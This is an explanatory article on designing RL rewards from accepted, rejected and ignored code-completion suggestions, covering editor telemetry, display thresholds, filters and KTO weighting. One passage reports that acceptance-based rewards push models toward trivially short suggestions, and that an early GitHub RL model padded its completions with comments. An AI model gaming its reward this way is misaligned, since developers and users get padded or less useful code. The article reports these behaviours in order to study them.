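# Designing rewards from accepted, rejected and ignored AI suggestions

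## What does a product record when someone uses or ignores a suggestion?

Implicit feedback is evidence about what people want that comes from recording what they do, not from asking them. Products built on language models collect a great deal of it. When a code editor proposes the next line, a writing assistant drafts a reply or a chatbot answers a question, the product can log whether the user took the output, left it unused, reworked it or deleted it afterwards. A suggestion is an output like these, which the user can choose whether to use. Developers convert the logged events into rewards, which are numbers that a training procedure uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely.

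Converting these events into rewards is difficult because none of them shows whether the suggestion was good. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion may delete the line a minute later. One who keeps typing may have read the suggestion and disagreed with it, or may never have looked. Designers need to know what a product logs before they can choose sensible rewards, and the most complete public information about this comes from code completion.

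### From request to end of life

Suppose a programmer is working in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as she types. She writes `total = ` and pauses, and `sum(prices)` appears in grey after her cursor. She can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to clear it, or keep typing.

A code editor can use one model generation across several keystrokes. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), a post by the team that builds the editor, describes what happens before the grey suggestion text appears. The extension first checks whether the user is typing out the previous suggestion and, if so, keeps showing it. Otherwise, it looks for a cached suggestion to reuse, and then for a model request still running from the last keystroke. If it finds neither, it builds a new prompt from the surrounding code and sends it to the model.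 It then cleans up the raw output and decides whether to show one line or several.

Many other generations never reach the screen. At JetBrains, another maker of code editors, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that only 31% of generations became visible suggestions and that users accepted 31% of those, or about 96 of every 1,000 generations. Copilot abandons a request if the developer has moved on before the model is ready, according to *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*. Products also withhold suggestions on purpose. JetBrains uses a trigger model, a small classifier that determines whether to call the language model, and a filter model that determines whether to show the result. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions also describes content filters, which block harmful or insecure code and, depending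 on the user's settings, code that matches public repositories.

Withholding suggestions also affects what data a product collects. De Moor and colleagues had to switch off the existing trigger and filter models to train new ones, because otherwise the labels would have come only from suggestions the old models had let through.

Once a suggestion does appear, the editor reports on it through callbacks, functions that it runs in the extension when something happens. Microsoft's interface file for VS Code defines separate ones for showing a suggestion, for partial acceptance (taking only some of it, with a field for how much) and for the end of the suggestion's life. The end-of-life callback carries one of three reasons:

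- **Accepted:** the user did something explicit to accept.
- **Rejected:** the user did something explicit to reject.
- **Ignored:** neither happened. Two further fields go with this reason. `supersededBy` names the newer suggestion that replaced this one, if there was one, and `userTypingDisagreed` is true or false.

The extra fields separate cases that a single "not accepted" label would merge. If the suggestion is `sum(prices)` and the programmer types `len(`, the suggestion ends as Ignored, with her typing recorded as disagreeing with it. If she types `su` and a longer suggestion replaces the first, the first also ends as Ignored, but with a successor recorded and no disagreement. If she types all eleven characters of `sum(prices)` by hand, she has written exactly what the model proposed, but Ignored is still the only definition that fits because she did not explicitly accept or reject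 the suggestion. The file still contains an older callback for rejection alone, which Microsoft has deprecated in favour of the end-of-life callback.

Another callback reports when the editor discards a whole list of candidates, with reasons such as Empty, TokenCancellation and LostRace. Most of these reasons describe the exchange between editor and model and don't indicate what the user thought of the suggestions. The "shown" event can also be wrong. *refactor(telemetry): Stop reporting show events for empty suggestions*, a code change at the software-hosting company GitLab, fixed an error that had caused its extension to log empty responses as shown. Acceptance rates computed from the earlier logs would be too low, because the empty responses inflated the count of suggestions shown.

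None of these callbacks tracks the text after the programmer accepts it. The product has to monitor the document to do that. In 2022, Copilot measured the retention of accepted code by checking at fixed intervals whether it was still there.

### One behaviour, several labels

Other logs divide the same behaviour differently from the interface file's three categories. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied Copilot logs from August 2022 in which continuing to type triggered a "reject" event. Programmers accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions shown, about one in five. For the other 135,284, the reject label doesn't distinguish a programmer who considered the suggestion and refused it from one who was in the middle of a word. Under the current VS Code definitions, a large share of those rejections would probably be recorded as Ignored.

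Terms for the same action vary, even within one company. In GitHub's current documentation, users "ignore" a code suggestion by continuing to type, but "reject" a suggested pull-request description (the note that accompanies a proposed code change) by doing the same. For next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes elsewhere in the file, GitHub reports how often developers hide a suggestion separately from how often they accept one. AWS's *User activity report metrics*, which covers the Amazon Q Developer assistant, counts a "dismissal" in inline chat when the user kept typing and made no explicit choice. More often, the word means nearly the opposite, an explicit refusal such as pressing Escape.

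Researchers who prepare training data often combine ignored and rejected suggestions. De Moor and colleagues treat a suggestion as a negative example whether the user ignored it or pressed Escape, yet their cancel rate, a measure of annoyance, counts only Escape, mouse clicks and cursor movements. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by RLinf, the team behind an open-source training framework, describes a modified editor plugin that reports `accepted=False` if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The plugin therefore reports the same result for a programmer who spends eleven seconds reading a suggestion as for one who immediately types over it.

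How much can the choice matter? Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged 55 programming students using a completion tool called Clover. They count typing a suggestion out by hand as an acceptance, and they count pressing Tab and then immediately editing the result as a rejection. Per student, the averages were:

| What the student did | Average count | Clover's label |
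|---|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and left the text alone | 17.1 | Accept |
| Typed the suggestion out by hand | 1.3 | Accept |
| Pressed Tab, then edited | 17.7 | Reject |
| Pressed Tab, then deleted everything | 0.6 | Reject |
| Ignored it | 36.3 | Reject |

The counts add up to 73. Students accepted 18.4 of them, or 25%, by Clover's rule. If every press of Tab counts as an acceptance and typing by hand does not, the figure for the same behavior is 35.4, or 48%. A developer who pools data from several products therefore has to map each label back to the keystrokes behind it. Where a product recorded only the label, as with the 2022 rejections, the distinction cannot be recovered.

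### How events enter training

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs, and for a completion tool the options include showing nothing. The reward is a number attached to each choice. A policy-gradient method lets the policy choose with some randomness, looks at the reward that each choice earned, and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded choices become more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the shape of a single update:

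Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here *s* is the situation (the code around the cursor), *a* is the output, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to that output. The gradient term ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more likely. Ψ is a score for how well the output did. A positive Ψ makes the output more likely next time, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The user's response affects the update only through Ψ, so misreading an event moves the parameters by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

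The calculation also assumes on-policy data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that the developers are training. After an update, logs from the previous version are no longer on-policy, so the developers need new data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the company behind the code editor Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its completion model and collect the data for the next training step. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

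In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by contrast, developers typically pay people to rate answers, or to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then train a reward model to predict how good an output is, and use its score as the reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that these judgements supply definite positive and negative examples, but cost money and are hard to collect at scale.

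Logged events are easy to collect in large numbers and come from people doing real work, but they lack most of what makes a comparison easy to interpret. A paid labeller is supposed to read both answers and has to give a verdict. A programmer sees only one suggestion while thinking about something else, and she doesn't have to respond. Mozannar and colleagues adopt the natural reading of an acceptance, which is that she preferred the suggestion to having no suggestion. This doesn't imply that it was the best available completion, since she might accept a mediocre line because it saves some typing.

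### Seen, liked, acted on

The log leaves out three facts: whether the user saw the suggestion, whether she liked it or would have liked it had she read it, and whether, if she liked it, she would show this through an action the product logs. The second fact is her latent preference. The response propensity is the probability that a user who likes an output acts on it in a logged way.

Research on recommender systems had already worked out part of this. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, model a click as exposure × relevance, where each factor is 0 or 1: a user clicks on an item only if she has come across it and it suits her. A missing click may mean only that she never saw the item. Wang and colleagues model a logged event in chat as preference × action. Their running example is copying. Users copy a good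 answer to a factual question into their notes, but they seldom copy a reply in open conversation, however satisfied they are. For a suggestion on a screen both kinds of gap can occur, which gives

acceptance = seen × liked × acted on.

Suppose a product shows 100 suggestions. Users see 80 of them, like 40 of those, and accept 20 of the ones they like. Of the 80 suggestions they don't accept, they never see 20, dislike 40, and like 20 but take no action that the product logs. The log records only that users accepted 20 suggestions and not the other 80, so it doesn't show which of these three things happened to each. A different group of users who saw all 100 suggestions, liked only 20, and accepted those 20 would produce the same log.

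Products can use the time a suggestion stays on screen to estimate whether someone saw it. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding assistant Cody, computes its acceptance rate only over suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Based on pilot studies, *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) assumes that a programmer who rejects a suggestion within 0.3 seconds hasn't read it. These cut-offs identify some clear cases of not reading, but a suggestion can stay on screen for ten seconds while the programmer looks at something else. In chat, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used gaze and mouse movements to track how far people read, and found that those who like a response tend to finish it. How much of an answer someone sees therefore depends partly on how much she likes it.

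A weakness of the product formula is that it treats every acceptance as a sign of liking. Clover was built to check for this kind of problem, and it occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Hutchison and colleagues found that students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted a larger share of these planted errors (a rank correlation of 0.73). Some of this correlation was inevitable, since someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too, but an acceptance log cannot reveal that habit. The students were beginners, so the size of the effect among professionals is unknown.

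Each event is therefore compatible with several states of the user's mind:

| Event | What the log establishes | Readings it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, never shown | The model produced text that did not reach the screen | None about the user; the text may have been good, bad or merely late |
| Shown | The text appeared on screen | She read it, glanced at it or missed it |
| Accepted | She pressed Tab or an equivalent | She liked it as it stood, wanted a starting point, or pressed Tab out of habit |
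| Partly accepted | She took a stated portion | She disliked the rest, or stopped early and typed it herself |
| Dismissed | She pressed Escape or an equivalent | She read and disliked it, or cleared it unread because it was in the way |
| Ignored, typing disagreed | She typed something else | She disliked it, never saw it, or already had her own equally good version in mind |
| Ignored, typing did not disagree | The suggestion ended without an explicit act or contrary typing | She typed the same text by hand, was still reading when a newer suggestion replaced it, or had turned to something else |
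| Edited after acceptance | Accepted text changed | It contained an error, was a useful draft, or needed adapting to a new plan |
| Deleted after acceptance | Accepted text disappeared | It was wrong, or it was right until the surrounding code changed |

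## How do the reward values decide when a model makes a suggestion?

When a programmer pauses, a completion model can show a suggestion or show nothing. Developers assign a reward to each possible user response, and the relative sizes of those rewards determine how likely the user must be to accept a suggestion for it to be worth showing. This threshold is easy to calculate, but good reward values are hard to find.

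### The display threshold

Suppose a product assigns a reward of *a* when the user accepts a suggestion, −*b* when she doesn't, and 0 when the model shows nothing, with *a* and *b* both positive. (This treats ignored and dismissed suggestions alike, a choice that the next section examines.) If she accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

a·p − b·(1 − p) = (a + b)·p − b

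Showing nothing earns 0, so the suggestion pays when

p > b / (a + b)

The reward values set a display threshold, which is the chance of acceptance above which a suggestion earns more on average than silence. In a post on Cursor Tab that Cursor published in September 2025, Jackson and colleagues want the model to suggest only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, so they assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to silence. If a programmer has typed `total = ` and the chance of acceptance is 60%, showing `sum(prices)` earns 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35 on average. On an empty line, where the programmer might do almost anything next, the chance might be 10%. A suggestion there earns −0.15 on average, which is worse than the 0 for showing nothing.

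In the same way, a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a non-acceptance sets the threshold at any target *t*. Multiplying both values by ten makes the training updates larger but doesn't change the threshold. Rewards of +1 and −1 set the threshold at 50%, although they may look neutral. If a product's users accept one suggestion in five, a 50% threshold would rule out at least 60% of the suggestions it shows.

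A higher threshold raises the acceptance rate but reduces the number of accepted suggestions. For example, out of 300 pauses in typing, a suggestion might have a 60% chance of being accepted at 100 of them, a 30% chance at another 100, and a 10% chance at the rest.

| Policy | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward at 0.75 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest | 300 | 100 | 33% | 25 |
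| Suggest above 25% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 40 |
| Suggest above 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 35 |

The strictest policy has the best acceptance rate but gives up 30 acceptances that were worth having at these reward values. *Windsurf Tab v2*, a post by Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, warns that an acceptance rate can be too high for this reason. A model that suggested one obvious completion an hour would have a very high acceptance rate but help very little. Cognition therefore held the frequency of predictions constant while it improved its model, and judged the result by how much code the model helped people write.

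### How Cursor trained its model

The reward that Cursor uses in production also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and showing more suggestions there. The company has not given the formula, but a larger reward for accepting longer suggestions would lower the threshold for showing them. If accepting five lines earned 3 instead of the example's 0.75 and the penalty stayed at 0.25, the threshold would fall from 25% to about 8%.

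If every acceptance earns the same reward, a model can earn more by suggesting less code, because the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model they had trained on Copilot logs to predict acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model score all the shortened versions. When the prompt already contained part of the solution, the highest-scoring version was no more than the first fifth of the remaining code on over 60 problems, and a single token (a word or fragment of code) on at least 40. Part of this bias may arise because the model learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem in the original Copilot, which aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate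 and so could favour short, simple suggestions. Rewarding length can encourage padding instead, and an early reinforcement-learning version at GitHub padded its completions with comments.

The policy-gradient updates push Cursor's model towards the threshold without requiring it to state its estimate of *p*. Suppose the model shows similar suggestions ten times and users accept four. The rewards add up to 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the updates make such suggestions more likely. If users accept only one, the total is −1.5, and the updates make such suggestions less likely. Some of the lost probability can move to showing nothing. Cursor repeats this every 1.5 to 2 hours with fresh on-policy data.

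The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 790 in the same amount of work and accept about 303. The number they don't accept would fall from 700 to 487. Some of this improvement may come from better suggestions, since the same training changes both what the model suggests and when.

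Two updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions followed a similar pattern. In May 2025, after developers complained of too many suggestions, GitHub released a model that showed 18.8% fewer and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. By the same arithmetic, the number of acceptances stayed the same. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so acceptances fell by about 4%. To make the model suggest edits less often, GitHub added training examples where the right action was to make no edit, and adjusted its thresholds for showing suggestions.

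### Pricing an interruption in seconds

Cursor's 25% is an illustrative target, and the formula doesn't explain why a designer should prefer it to 15% or 40%. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the programmer's time. If the product shows a suggestion, she first spends time verifying it. She then either accepts it and spends time editing it, or rejects it and writes the code herself. If the product shows nothing, she writes the code herself from the start. With *V* for verification time, *E* for editing time, *W* for writing time and *L* for any latency (time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear), the average time saved is

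W − [V + p·E + (1 − p)·W] − L = p·(W − E) − V − L

This is positive when

p > (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose a programmer needs 3 seconds to verify a suggestion that arrives without delay and 5 seconds to edit it if she accepts it, while writing the code by hand would take 20 seconds. The threshold is 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. An acceptance saves 20 − 3 − 5 = 12 seconds and a rejection wastes 3, so the reward values are *a* = 12 and *b* = 3, which give the same threshold, b/(a + b) = 20%. If she also has to wait 1.5 seconds for the suggestion, the threshold rises to 30%. If she keeps typing until the suggestion appears, she loses no time to the delay and the threshold stays at 20%.

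The derivation assumes that the programmer can only accept or reject a suggestion, that editing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code after rejecting one, and that a rejected suggestion doesn't affect how fast she writes afterwards. The threshold is sensitive to the last assumption. If a wrong suggestion reminds her of the function she needs and cuts her writing time from 20 seconds to 18, the threshold in the example falls from 20% to about 8%. If it distracts her and adds 2 seconds, the threshold rises to about 29%.

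The formula also gives a different threshold for each suggestion. A suggestion that takes one second to check and saves ten seconds of typing has a threshold of 10%. A long function that takes 30 seconds to check and saves 60 seconds of writing, after edits, has a threshold of 50%. A single pair of reward values sets the same threshold for every suggestion.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate the time terms well. Their best predictor of verification time explained only 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13) and did little better than guessing the median every time. They suggest that verification times vary widely and depend on things the log doesn't record, such as whether the programmer is reading the suggestion or looking at documentation. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point. Adding those labels raised the accuracy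 of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Editing and writing times are even harder to estimate, partly because both include the effect of later suggestions. Also, nobody observes how long a programmer would have taken to write the code she accepted.

The formula doesn't capture some of the harm a bad suggestion can do. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a VS Code feature that proposes jumping to another part of the file. An unnecessary jump interrupts the programmer and makes her less likely to trust the next one, which can lower the value of later good suggestions.

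Users also disagree about how much interruption they will put up with. In interviews, Cognition found that some people called a model too aggressive while others called the same model not bold enough, so it let users set the level of "aggression". The time formula gives one reason to expect such differences, because a programmer who needs 40 seconds to write the code in the earlier example has a threshold of about 9%, less than half that of a colleague who needs 20. In practice, developers choose the reward values by judging how readily the product should make suggestions, then test that judgement on users.

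### Filtering suggestions or retraining the model

A product can apply a threshold without changing the model that writes the suggestions, by training a separate classifier to estimate *p* and hiding any suggestion that scores below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues say Copilot worked this way in 2022, using a small model with 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. They interpret the score as an estimate of the chance of acceptance, although GitHub had not confirmed this.

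Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate filter with two stages. The first predictor uses only the code and the recent history of the session. If it predicts with enough confidence that the user would reject a suggestion, the system doesn't generate one. Otherwise, the system generates a suggestion and uses a second predictor, which also examines the suggestion, to decide whether to show it. In 2023, they tested the filter on the logs of 535 programmers. It would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions that Copilot had shown, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions.

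For every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, of which users accepted 225, the filter would have hidden 253 and lost about 13 acceptances, raising the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 28%. A stricter setting that ignored the cost of generation would have hidden 529 and lost about 46 acceptances, raising the rate to 38%. The paper gives 45.6% for this setting and calls it a likely overestimate. Its formula subtracts only about 10 of the 46 lost acceptances. Even with the stricter setting, users had accepted only 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, far below the 20% threshold in the time example. These results were calculated from old logs, and no programmer worked with the filter on.

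JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter whose training gave extra weight to explicit acceptances and cancellations, and less weight to acceptances that the user then edited heavily. The filter takes up 2.5 megabytes and runs on the user's own machine in one or two milliseconds. In randomised tests on live users, it raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code that came from completions held steady.

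The company's later tests suggest that filtering does cost some completed code. De Moor and colleagues report these relative changes, where an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant:

| Control model and language | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancellations | Share of code from completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
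| Filter, Kotlin | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The filter tests had between 62 and 151 users in each group, too few to tell whether the drop in completed code was real. The drop appeared in all three languages, however, and the trigger test, with about 1,750 users in each group, also showed a small but statistically significant drop. The trigger's gains look modest because both groups in that test already had a filter.

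The trigger test also showed a limit of the threshold calculation, which treats each suggestion as a separate decision. The trigger model blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of generations per user fell by only 13.8%. When the product withheld a suggestion, users kept typing and created new occasions for one, so withholding a suggestion may only postpone it.

Before-and-after comparisons can make a filter look better than it is. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that uses only behaviour such as typing speed and recent acceptances. After they switched it on, it blocked 35% of requests and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But the number of acceptances also rose, from 427 to 486, despite slightly fewer requests, and blocking requests can't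 directly produce extra acceptances. On held-out data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that users had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted, which would raise the acceptance rate to about 27%. The rest of the rise probably came from other changes between the two periods, such as different tasks or the nine active users' growing familiarity with the tool.

A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, and weighting the training examples can distort it. Al Awad and colleagues gave more weight to accepted examples, which rejections outnumbered 4.4 to 1. Their trigger operated at a score of 0.10. If that score were a probability, it would imply that one acceptance is worth nine interruptions. If the weights exactly offset the imbalance, however, it would correspond to a true acceptance chance of about 2.5%. A team that uses weights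 like these has to convert the scores back into probabilities before comparing them with b/(a + b).

A filter needs few resources, and its developers can move the threshold in an afternoon or set a different one for each user. Its main weakness is that it can only remove suggestions. Training the model itself can improve both the suggestions and their timing, and de Moor and colleagues name Cursor's method as a possible way to do without a separate trigger. However, the threshold then becomes part of the model's parameters, so changing it requires retraining. Cursor also has to run its model on every user action, even when it makes no suggestion, whereas a trigger can avoid those unneeded runs. Neither method collects user responses to the suggestions it withholds.

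Training can both reduce rejections and increase the amount of code written through suggestions, where a stricter filter would improve one only by worsening the other. VS Code's long-distance feature, which predicts jumps to distant edits, is an example. Its first version learned from recorded editing sessions and suggested jumps too often, because few of its examples called for staying put. After the team added more such examples, a randomised test found 23% more code written through next edit suggestions, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones. Duvvur and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward predicted jumps that landed close to where the programmer's cursor later went, and to penalise unnecessary ones. They report that this lowered rejections and increased the amount of code written, but they give no figures for this second stage.

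Penalties can also make a model more cautious than the threshold requires. Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes Qoder NEXT, a model that proposes several edits in sequence. Suppose it proposes updating a user's record and then deleting it, when the programmer wanted to update the record and save it. A penalty on the whole sequence also lowers the probability of the correct update. The company found that models trained this way suppressed good predictions and made suggestions in fewer situations. To correct this, it applied the penalty only at the first step where the rejected sequence departs from the accepted one.

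### Learning from unpaired examples

Cursor's method requires a live product with heavy traffic. A team that has only a stored log needs another way to train on acceptances and rejections. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Completion logs seldom contain such pairs because programmers usually see one suggestion at a time.

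Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that uses each example on its own. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. It needs only a label for each output, desirable or undesirable. Training starts from a frozen reference copy of the model, π_ref, and measures how far the new model has moved towards an output *y* in a context *x*:

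r = log [ πθ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

A positive *r* means that training has made the output more likely. KTO compares *r* with a baseline, z₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference copy overall. The value of an example is then

- **desirable:** λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))
- **undesirable:** λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. Training raises the average value, which makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much each kind of example counts.

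The weights matter because rejections usually outnumber acceptances. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the number of desirable examples times λ_D is between 1 and 1.5 times the number of undesirable examples times λ_U. In the 2022 Copilot log, rejections outnumber acceptances by about four to one, so with λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between about 4 and 6.

These weights imply a break-even point much like the display threshold. Suppose the same suggestion appears many times in the same context and users accept it with probability *p*. The upward and downward pushes on it are in the ratio λ_D·p to λ_U·(1 − p), so training makes the suggestion more likely when

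p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights for accepted and rejected suggestions, the break-even acceptance rate is 50%, and training on the Copilot log would make most of Copilot's suggestions less likely. Weighting accepted suggestions 4 and rejected ones 1 lowers the break-even rate to 20%, about the average acceptance rate in that log, and weights of 6 and 1 lower it to 14%. Unlike Cursor's reward, KTO assigns no value to showing nothing. When training makes a rejected suggestion less likely, it may make another suggestion more likely instead of teaching the model to show nothing, so a team that uses KTO on such a log still needs a filter or some examples in which the right output is no suggestion.

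KTO coped well with imbalance in experiments. When 90% of the desirable examples for the Llama-7B model were discarded and λ_D was set to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. The labels in that test came from deliberate comparisons, though, whereas a completion log may record a rejection for a suggestion that nobody read. KTO offers some protection against wrong labels, because examples far from the baseline in either direction have little influence on the updates. This limits the effect of an accidental press of Tab if the model has come to treat the accepted suggestion as very unlikely, but it also limits the effect of correct suggestions that are hard to learn.

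## Should an ignored suggestion count as a rejection?

Cursor's published example gives a reward of −0.25 to every suggestion the user doesn't accept, whether the user dismisses it with Escape or types past it. Developers whose logs distinguish dismissed suggestions from ignored ones can give an ignored suggestion the full penalty, a smaller penalty or a reward of zero. They can also remove it from the training data, or score it according to circumstances such as how long it was on screen and what the user typed next.

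Counting ignored suggestions as rejections can reverse what the model learns. Suppose users accept 20 of every 100 suggestions, dismiss 5 and ignore 75, and the reward is 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each dismissal. If ignored suggestions score zero, the total reward is 20 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = 13.75. Counting them as rejections subtracts another 75 × 0.25 = 18.75, which makes the total −5.

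| Score for an ignored suggestion | Average reward per suggestion |
|---|---|
| Full penalty, −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Small penalty, −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Zero | +0.1375 |
| Removed from the data | +0.55, over the 25 that remain |
| Split: −0.25 for the 40 where the user had time to read and typed something else, 0 for the other 35 | +0.0375 |

Showing nothing earns 0, so under the full penalty the model learns to show nothing in situations like these. Under each of the other rules, it learns to make the suggestion. The model learns to show nothing once the penalty exceeds 13.75 / 75, or about 0.18.

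If an ignored suggestion gets the full penalty for a rejection, the model learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Giving ignored suggestions a reward of zero removes that threshold. A suggestion then earns a positive average reward whenever acceptances number more than a third of rejections, however rare both are. For example, if 2% of users accept a suggestion, 5% reject it and 93% ignore it, its average reward is 0.02 × 0.75 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the model learns to show it even though its acceptance rate is well below 25%.

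### Removing an example or scoring it zero

In a plain policy gradient, removing ignored suggestions updates the model in the same direction as scoring them zero, because an example with zero reward doesn't change the parameters. Only the step size differs: if 75 of 100 suggestions are ignored, removing them makes the step four times as large, because the gradient is averaged over 25 examples instead of 100. A lower learning rate can offset this.

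Many policy-gradient methods first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that the model learns from whether an outcome was better or worse than usual. The two treatments then come apart:

| Outcome | Ignored scored zero (baseline 0.1375) | Ignored removed (baseline 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | +0.6125 | +0.20 |
| Dismissed | −0.3875 | −0.80 |
| Ignored | −0.1375 | No update |

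A zero is now below average, so training on it lowers the ignored suggestion's probability. Removing the suggestion from the data has the same effect as scoring it at the baseline. If the model can also show nothing, removing ignored suggestions can make training favour a suggestion that users ignore over no suggestion. Suppose the data include 100 more pauses at which the model showed nothing, each with a reward of 0. If ignored suggestions score zero, the baseline is 13.75 / 200, or about 0.07, and an ignored suggestion and an empty screen both fall 0.07 below it. If the developers remove the ignored suggestions, the baseline is 13.75 / 125 = 0.11. The empty screens then fall 0.11 below it, while the ignored suggestions get no negative score.

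The baseline subtracted from a reward may depend on the situation but not on the action, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains. A constant baseline meets this condition if every example stays in the data, and the average direction of the update doesn't change. Removing ignored suggestions breaks the condition, because whether the baseline is subtracted then depends on how users responded to the action. Developers who want to drop ignored suggestions should therefore check whether their training code subtracts an average. RLinf, for instance, trains without a critic, the component that normally estimates a baseline.

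A reward of zero is also hard to interpret for a learner that tries to find the best action. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that such a learner could reasonably keep its choice, because 0 is better than −1, or change it, because another choice might have earned +1.

### Why users leave suggestions unanswered

Penalising an ignored suggestion is a fair judgement of its text only if people ignore suggestions mainly because of the text. Often they are doing something else. In the logs of Clover, a completion tool for students, Hutchison and colleagues count even clicking elsewhere or running the program as a rejection, so a student who runs her code to check the previous line is counted as rejecting whatever suggestion is on screen.

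Mozannar and colleagues predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion more accurately when they added the programmers' own labels of what they were doing. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.6% when the researchers tested the predictions on programmers whose data they had held out. The 21 participants labeled 1,096 suggestions using twelve mental states. They chose the labels afterwards, when they knew which suggestions they had accepted, so some labels may partly reflect the outcome. The size of the gain still suggests that a programmer might accept a suggestion at one moment but not at another, depending on what they are doing when it appears.

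Timing is another cause. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, nine developers used an assistant that at first showed suggestions after every keystroke, later after a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally after a delay that adapted to the user. The adaptive delay grew shorter when the developer had accepted many suggestions in the last minute and longer when she had accepted few. It ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds while she was writing code and from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds while she was debugging. Rejections within 0.3 seconds count as blind, meaning the developer didn't read the suggestion.

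| Delay | Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Blind share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

(The paper's abstract says that blind rejections fell from 8.3%, but that figure is a share of all suggestions, whereas the 0.36% is a share of rejections.)

Most of the fall came from the fixed delay. Blind rejections explain little of the rise in acceptance, because removing all 453 from the first phase would raise its acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. The delays may have helped mainly by holding suggestions back until the developer had stopped to think. The phases ran one after another, so changes in the developers' work could account for some of the difference.

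Penalizing ignored suggestions as fully as rejections would lower the text's score because of these timing problems. With Cursor's example rewards, the average score is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, so it would be −0.20 with no delay and −0.06 with the adaptive delay. A model that cannot control the delay can respond to the lower score only by changing its text or showing less of it.

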